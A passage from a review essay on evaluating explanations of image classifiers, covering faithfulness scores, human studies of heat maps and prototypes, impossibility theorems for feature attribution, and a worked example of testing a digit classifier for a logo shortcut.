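| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | **46.4%** |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% | 37.2% |

The first column covers birds that the network classified correctly, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. Grad-CAM came first on this task and last on the other. With every kind of explanation, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Grad-CAM maps helped people less when the network had misclassified the bird. They then chose the right class only 26.4% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

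Kim and colleagues simplified the prototype explanations they showed people. They hid ProtoPNet's similarity scores and weights. ProtoTree can take up to ten decisions, but they showed people the earlier ones and asked them to make only the last two. Colin and colleagues call such adjustments unfair, since users would have to deal with that complexity. Davoodi and colleagues object that participants no longer followed the network's procedure, and found that people predicted ProtoPNet's decisions almost perfectly when shown the relative strengths of its matches. But predicting the network's decisions is a different goal from catching its mistakes, and a full set of scores may be just as convincing when the network is wrong.

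### Looking for a fault that nobody has named

An engineer who checks a classifier before release doesn't know which fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recreated this situation with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a visual cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the cue to images of other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if it assigned fewer than 10%.

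Attribution maps could confirm a visible cue when the evaluator knew about it and chose images that contained it. They did much worse with the blur. They also wrongly highlighted cues that a normal classifier didn't use. When the evaluator had only images without the cue, the maps could not conclusively distinguish faulty classifiers from normal ones.

That last failure does not necessarily mean the maps are unfaithful. An X-ray without a tag has no tag to highlight, so a map of that image can be accurate without revealing that the model relies on tags.

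Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some saw maps made with SmoothGrad, others the most influential training images, and others results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user supplies. None of these helped people who hadn't heard about the possible cues. Only TCAV helped those who had, and only when the cue was visible. An automatic comparison could find visible cues in the maps, but seeing the maps was not enough to change people's judgement of the classifier. They note that more favourable results, including their own from 2020, came from tests in which the cue was known in advance.

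*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective even for unknown cues, and proposes a way to score this for every type of explanation. Such a score can show that a cue leaves a trace in the explanations, but testing whether a person would notice the trace requires another experiment.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a deliberate fault that makes the network mislabel images containing a particular trigger. Four triggers were pasted patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label almost any image a bullfrog. Four were visual styles, such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made the network label the image a cicada.

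Researchers gave 16 attribution methods images containing a patch trigger, then measured how well each method's map correlated with the area the patch covered. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector, and only occlusion did so consistently. In Klein and colleagues' large comparison, occlusion ranked 15th of 17 on the deletion score, so a developer choosing by that score would probably have passed over the best method for locating the patch. However, the two studies used different networks and settings, and a compact square patch suits occlusion, which works by covering squares of the image.

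Nine other methods generated or searched for pictures without access to any image containing a trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at ten pictures per trojan and picked the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single method averaged as much as 50%. The best methods searched for patches that would fool the network, which is close to the goal itself. Feature visualisation built from waves showed no convincing success. Another version, which drew the image with a small pattern-generating network, was among the better methods when applied to the same class outputs. No method was generally successful on the style triggers.

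Casper and colleagues conclude that generated pictures accomplish more than attribution maps with less information, since they need no example of the fault. This is a practical advantage, but the experiment doesn't measure its size. It scored attribution maps by pixel correlation and generated pictures by correct human answers, so there is no common scale. A map with a low correlation might still make the smiley face obvious. The test was also easier than real debugging, where people don't have eight options to choose from and the fault may be weaker than a planted one.

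### Small studies and poor displays

The objection that the human studies are too small to overturn anything has some merit. Colin and colleagues compared only six methods per task, and with six points a correlation must reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They could easily have missed a moderate link between deletion scores and utility. They also tested only deletion, whose rankings change with the replacement value, so a better faithfulness score might have predicted utility more accurately.

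The choice of task matters at least as much as the number of people. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes reducing a network to a few visual concepts and showing these to people as heat maps. People's accuracy at telling apart five similar kinds of seagull rose from 56% to 72%. This approach did not help with four categories of breast cancer cells, because people did almost as well as the network after brief practice. The researchers recommend asking people to predict the answers of several networks of different accuracy, so that someone who knows the right answers can't appear to understand the network. They also recommend running successively larger studies, as in drug trials, and publishing the failures.

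Another reply is that a faithful explanation may fail because of how it is displayed. BagNet predicts the class whose heat map has the highest sum, so anyone who could add up the four maps would identify its prediction every time. But people did so only 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, because the colours were too similar for them to tell which map had the highest sum. Printing the four sums beside the maps would solve this problem without making the explanation more faithful.

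These replies weaken the claim that faithfulness is irrelevant to users. But a faithfulness score still can't replace a test with users, because a score computed without people doesn't measure whether they can read the display. How much faithfulness matters also seems to depend on the goal. The control maps that ignored the classifier didn't reliably help people predict its output, while the object finder was as good as Grad-CAM for people judging a label. Trust is a poor substitute for either test. In several of the studies behind *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, simple heat maps raised people's trust in the network without improving their ability to predict its output, and sometimes reduced that ability.

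### Where success carried over

The evidence covers only some pairs of goals:

| Success at this | Did it predict success at this? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | ROAD | Yes, for the trained explainer, but not for MDA |
| Deletion and insertion | Keeping confidence high when the map masks the image | Mixed |
| Deletion | Teaching people to predict the classifier | Not found, with six methods |
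| Simplicity by JPEG compression | Teaching people to predict the classifier | Found on one task, unclear on another |
| Covering the object | Helping people judge a label | Very weak at best |
| Helping people choose among four predictions | Helping people reject a wrong one | No, Grad-CAM went from first to last |
| Confirming a known cue | Revealing an unknown one | Not found |

None of these experiments tested whether a circuit with high faithfulness and few units helps an engineer find a fault, or whether a prototype with high purity helps people catch a network's mistakes. Żukowska and colleagues' defence against misleading text shows that a circuit can be useful for a repair, but without a comparison of high-scoring and low-scoring circuits, it doesn't show that the scores predict usefulness. There is also little evidence on counterfactuals. Colin and colleagues describe a study on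 synthetic images in which neither counterfactuals nor concept-based explanations helped people identify the features that biased a classifier. That result doesn't show whether counterfactuals with better distance or realism scores are more useful.

Medical imaging has the same gap. Poolpol and colleagues leave for future work how their faithfulness scores relate to clinicians' trust and to clinical usefulness. They cite earlier work in which attention maps did well on quantitative tests and radiologists found them useful. This is encouraging, but a radiologist may find a map useful because it marks the lesion, even if the classifier didn't use the lesion.

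## Do theorems rule out a universal score, and how should one choose without it?

Theorems can cover untested cases, whereas experiments can't rule out a better score because nobody can test every possible one. The best-known theorems concern attribution methods, so drawing a conclusion about scores from them requires a further argument.

### The same attribution for different behaviour

A developer may want to know whether a network's output would respond if the grey level of one pixel changed slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, judge any way of answering by its worst case. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering "responds" for any network that does respond. Its specificity is the lowest probability of answering "ignores" for any network that ignores the pixel. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, while always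 answering "responds" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. They prove that for anyone who sees only the attributions from a complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing. Complete refers to the completeness axiom, by which attributions add up to the change in output from the reference. Linear means that if a network simply adds up separate functions of each pixel, a pixel's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both.

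A one-pixel network shows how the proof works. The pixel's value is 0.8, the reference is 0, and the developer cares about values from 0.7 to 0.9. Completeness requires the attribution to equal *f*(0.8) − *f*(0).

| Network | Output from 0.7 to 0.9 | Output at 0 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the pixel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responds nearby | *x* − 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Responds only further away | 0 | −1 | 1 |

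A pixel can get an attribution of 0 whether or not the network responds to it, and an attribution of 1 even if the network doesn't respond to it in the range of interest. Bilodeau and colleagues show that bending the function between the range of interest and the reference can produce any combination of attribution and local behaviour. This requires a reference that lies at least partly outside that range and a class of networks that can represent such functions, which ordinary networks of moderate size can do.

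The theorem shows that one cannot infer the model's local behaviour from the attribution, even when the method satisfies both axioms. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but the two axioms are compatible, since integrated gradients satisfies both.

The theorem also covers the worst network in the class, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten small networks each on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, changing single pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance at predicting whether brightening a pixel would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that pixel. So did the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs on altered copies of the image. But a single pixel usually has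 little effect on how a digit is classified, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger regions such as a watermark.

The gradient can still be used to tell reliably whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes, and all these methods recover the behaviour of a linear model. Whether the gradient at one point is informative about the model's labels elsewhere depends on what one can assume about the network. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that it is uninformative if the model could be any polynomial, because some polynomial fits that gradient and any labels at other points. It becomes informative if the model's gradients are bounded and change smoothly.

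Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the network directly. If the output changes by at most *L* per unit of grey level, a response of size ε cannot hide in a very narrow range of values, so random samples will probably find it. For one pixel and changes of up to δ, they give the sensitivity after *n* evaluations as

1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))^*n*

With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations give a sensitivity of 92% with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For ten pixels that may act together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 evaluations, which is feasible for a small classifier, but testing every pixel of a photograph at once is infeasible.

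### No straight line fits everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight attribution methods do the same kind of thing. Each replaces the network *f* near an image *x* with a simple function *g*, usually linear, chosen to minimise the average mismatch:

*g** = argmin_g E_{ξ∼Z} ℓ(*f*, *g*, *x*, ξ)

Here ξ is a random alteration of the image, drawn from the distribution *Z*, and ℓ measures the mismatch. For example, the gradient uses tiny additive changes, while occlusion removes one feature at a time. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT fall outside this framework.

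Take a network with one pixel and the output *x*², and suppose the pixel's value is 1. The gradient there is 2 and the occlusion value is 1. Drawing each as a straight line through the present output gives these predictions:

| | Pixel lowered to 0.9 | Pixel set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual output | 0.81 | 0 |
| Gradient line, 2*x* − 1 | 0.80 | −1 |
| Occlusion line, *x* | 0.90 | 0 |

The gradient line is better for the small change and the occlusion line is better for removal. No straight line is accurate across the whole range, because each one misses the curve by at least 1/8 somewhere between 0 and 1. Han and colleagues' theorem generalises this result. If every simple function is wrong by at least *d* somewhere, then any explanation, however good in its own neighbourhood, is wrong by at least *d* in some other neighbourhood. The proof works by finding an input where the explanation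 fails and building a neighbourhood containing that input.

That neighbourhood may contain only images nobody cares about, so the theorem does not rule out an explanation that works for every practical purpose. The theorem also does not apply when the network is as simple as the explanation, since *d* is then zero. Even then, a single winner on pixel-removal scores is not guaranteed, as Picard and colleagues showed with linear models.

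Han and colleagues found the same dependence in a network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 statistics. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should have little effect. Occlusion, KernelSHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when the researchers set those features to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added noise. Anyone who picks a replacement value for a pixel-removal score therefore also picks a neighbourhood, which tends to favour a particular group of methods.

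### Rankings that have to survive retraining

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no single ranking of features for a family of trained models can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear (strongly correlated) and different models therefore rank them in opposite orders. A ranking is faithful if it follows each model's own attributions, stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it orders every pair of features.

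To illustrate the proof with the decoy digits, suppose one trained network relies more on the top-left square and another relies more on the bottom-right. A complete ranking has to put one square above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for both networks. Either order contradicts the attributions for one of the networks.

A developer who has only one network to debug can give up stability without losing anything. Someone who wants to describe the whole family can instead give up completeness and report a tie, for example by averaging the attributions over many retrained models. But the average may not describe any of those models. If the network in use relies only on the top-left square, an average that credits all four squares equally gives credit to three squares that the network doesn't use.

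Caraker and colleagues tested averaging on tabular data rather than images. In models trained on breast-cancer measurements, two almost interchangeable features swapped places in about 45% of comparisons between single models and in 30% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. The rate fell to zero for averages of 50, but the researchers had only 50 models to draw from, so this result proves little.

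The theorem also takes each model's attributions as the standard of faithfulness, so it cannot help decide whether those attributions came from a good method.

### From methods to scores

None of these theorems is about scores, but the *x*² network rules out one kind of universal score, a single fixed number per explanation that predicts success for every purpose. The gradient line predicts the effect of small changes better and the occlusion line predicts the effect of removal better, so the score would have to rank the gradient line both above and below the occlusion line. The four-feature example leads to the same conclusion, since each of its three maps did best on a different test.

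This argument still allows many kinds of useful score. A score can take the purpose as an input and give a different number for each purpose. It can also be reliable for one purpose across many networks, or across the limited range of images found in a particular application. Restricting the images in this way also loosens Rao's limit on simple explanations.

### Three sources of disagreement

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the variety of faithfulness scores is what one should expect, because the word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation has to get right. They write each score as

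faithfulness = A_{ω∼ν} [ ℓ(ω) ]

where ν determines which altered inputs the evaluator compares with the original, ℓ determines what counts as a favourable output for each comparison, and A combines the results. Infidelity and comprehensiveness, for example, differ in both ν and ℓ. Someone could agree that an explanation must be accurate about the model's behaviour and still choose either.

People who disagree about a score might hold rival concepts of faithfulness, specify a shared concept differently, or measure the same specification with error. Shanklin and colleagues think different specifications best explain the disagreement among the eight scores they study. Their formula reproduces each score's ranking exactly, so the scores define different quantities rather than measuring the same one with error. They add that a heat map's meaning has to come from its use, because the map doesn't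 come with a statement of what it means.

This is convincing for the eight scores, but the framework partly guarantees the result because it only covers scores that compare the model's outputs on different inputs. That excludes any concept of faithfulness based on the model's internal computation. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that such a concept is possible, and it appears in research on circuits, where Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish matching the outputs from matching the intermediate steps. Across all kinds of explanations of image classifiers, some of the disagreement is therefore about what faithfulness means.

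Some of the disagreement is also measurement error, and the right response to that is to fix the error. Rong and colleagues' less visible fill reduced the conflict between the two removal orders more than it should have if the conflict had come entirely from different specifications. Lee and colleagues removed a large error in DeepLIFT's attributions by moving one step in the software.

Better measurement has not achieved much more than that. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied ROAD to eight methods with a ResNet-18 for satellite images and an Inception-v4 for photographs of food. None of the correlations between the resulting rankings reached 0.8, the paper's threshold for strong agreement. This is consistent with Rong and colleagues, whose correlation of 0.61 between the two orders would also miss that threshold. ROAD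 may still be accurate, because a method may be more faithful on one network than on another. But the results show that a repair that improves agreement between one pair of rankings may not produce a ranking that holds for other networks and datasets.

To find out whether scores disagree because of their specification or their measurement, an evaluator can often use a model small enough to calculate every output. Measurement caused the disagreement if it disappears with exact calculation, but not if it remains, as in the four-feature example.

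### How far the purpose decides

If the disagreement comes from the specification, someone has to justify a choice for each use. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. These notices must accurately state the principal reasons for the decision.

In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise a risk score by 4 only when they occur together. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice limited to two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting the figure for credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

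Replacing one factor at a time would solve this problem, but if either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, replacing only one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notices favours comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualifies. They find no equally clear answer on how to divide joint effects, so the purpose narrows the choice of score but does not always settle it.

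### Formalise, diversify, validate or average

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, want researchers to define the problem formally before designing a method or a score. They object that popular methods give importance to features that are statistically independent of the label. Suppose one pixel records ink plus glare and another records only the glare. A network can recover the ink by subtracting the second from the first. It then uses the glare pixel even though that pixel is independent of the label.

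Whether a map should mark that pixel depends on the question. A scientist looking for signs of a disease in a scan would be misled if the map marked the equivalent of the glare pixel, while an engineer who wants to know what the network computes needs to see it. With a formal definition, the designer would have to say which of them the map is for, but one map still wouldn't be right for both.

*Position* (2026), which calls on the field to put foundations before ad hoc methods, similarly recommends that researchers define the concrete problem they address. It criticizes many methods for having free parameters whose meaning nobody has specified. The replacement value in a pixel-removal score is an example. Sarpong and Commey ask only that authors report the assumptions behind each map, including the reference, what it means for a feature to be absent, and which alterations count as local.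 Reporting these assumptions makes bad choices easier to spot, but it doesn't justify the choices made.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a good explanation has several virtues. Besides accuracy and simplicity, they value fruitfulness, which is how well an explanation predicts data that its author had not seen. They also want explanations to be hard to vary, meaning that no small edit improves

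log(accuracy) − complexity

This penalises explanations patched with exceptions to fit awkward cases. Fruitfulness is a practical addition to the usual scores, since a researcher who has found a circuit on one set of images can test it on another. But a list of virtues doesn't tell anyone what to do when they conflict. The formula for hard-to-vary explanations does trade accuracy against complexity, but like description length, it depends on how one measures complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three measures of simplicity (the number of entities, the length of the description and the length of the shortest program) and accept that these may rank explanations differently.

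Other researchers test the scores themselves. Hedström and colleagues built MetaQuantus in 2023 to identify reliable scores, and Shanklin and colleagues describe a study that checked how often each score preferred a faithful explanation to a random one. Such tests are worth running before any comparison, because a score that often prefers random maps is useless for most purposes. Passing them is weaker evidence that a score is useful because, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, a score can reliably measure something other than what the user needs.

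Duan and colleagues instead combine rankings. Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, covers 26 settings drawn from six convolutional networks, four datasets and both removal orders. For each pair of methods A and B, it calculates the share *P* of settings in which A beats B, and then looks for values κ that satisfy

κ_A − κ_B = log [ *P* / (1 − *P*) ]

If one method beats another in 20 of the 26 settings, its score should be higher by log(20/6), or 1.20. Gradient times input came first with a score of 2.32, followed by integrated gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. Deconvolution, an early method that sends signals backwards through the network, came last with −3.97.

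The rankings in individual settings varied a great deal. Only two of 18 comparisons between networks on the same dataset, five of 18 between datasets, and none of nine between removal orders showed strong agreement. The rankings were stable only across training stages of the same network. A leaderboard is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the application, but a developer with a particular network would do better to test on that network.

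Duan and colleagues hope that a wide range of settings will neutralise the bias from removing pixels, which requires the bias to differ between settings. All 26 settings remove pixels, so an advantage that removal gives to one type of method could survive the averaging. The winner's poor results on FunnyBirds are another reason for caution. LATEC's average over many scores has the same weakness when several of the scores work alike.

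### A logo in the corner

Suppose a developer has a LeNet that reads digits from scanned forms. Many of the 4s in the training data came from one office, whose scanner prints a small logo in the top-left corner. The developer suspects that the network has learned to recognize 4s by the logo.

"The network relies on the logo" is too vague to test. A better claim is that the logo can change the digit the network outputs. This claim is about labels, so a small change in a logit counts only if it changes the label.

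The developer erases the logo from 500 images of 4s and adds it to 500 images of other digits. Plain paper fills the erased corner, as on most forms, so the altered images resemble ones the network has seen. Both changes are necessary because the network might be able to use either the logo or the strokes to identify a 4.

The score is the percentage of images whose label changes, and the developer decides beforehand what percentage would be too high, say 1%. The average change in the logit would be less suitable, because a few serious failures could be hidden by hundreds of images that the logo doesn't affect.

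As a control, the developer puts a different mark, equally large and dark, in the same corner of the same 500 images of other digits. If this mark changes as many labels as the logo does, the network is reacting to any ink in the corner, which is a different fault and needs a different repair. The developer also runs the test on a second network, as Zhou and colleagues advise, trained so that only the logo predicts the label. If the test does not detect the logo's effect there, the test is faulty.

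The table gives invented results for three possible networks, as the share of labels that change.

| Change to the image | Ignores the logo | Needs the logo | Can use logo or strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the logo from 4s | 0.2% | 70% | 0.6% |
| Add the logo to other digits | 0.2% | 85% | 60% |
| Add a different mark to other digits | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The network in the last column would pass a test that only erased the logo, even though adding the logo makes it misclassify most other digits. A deletion score computed on the 4s could miss the problem too, because it also only removes evidence. A localisation score that rewards attribution on the digit would be even worse, as with the decoy digits.

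The developer can answer the question directly, without an attribution map, by running about 2,500 evaluations, counting the unaltered images, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. A map becomes useful when nobody suspects a particular feature and the developer wants to know where to look. The developer can then choose the method that most reliably highlights the logo for the network trained to depend on it, and compare its map with a random map and an edge detector's output. If the map highlights an unexpected region, such as a fold in the paper, the developer can repeat the test by adding and erasing the fold.
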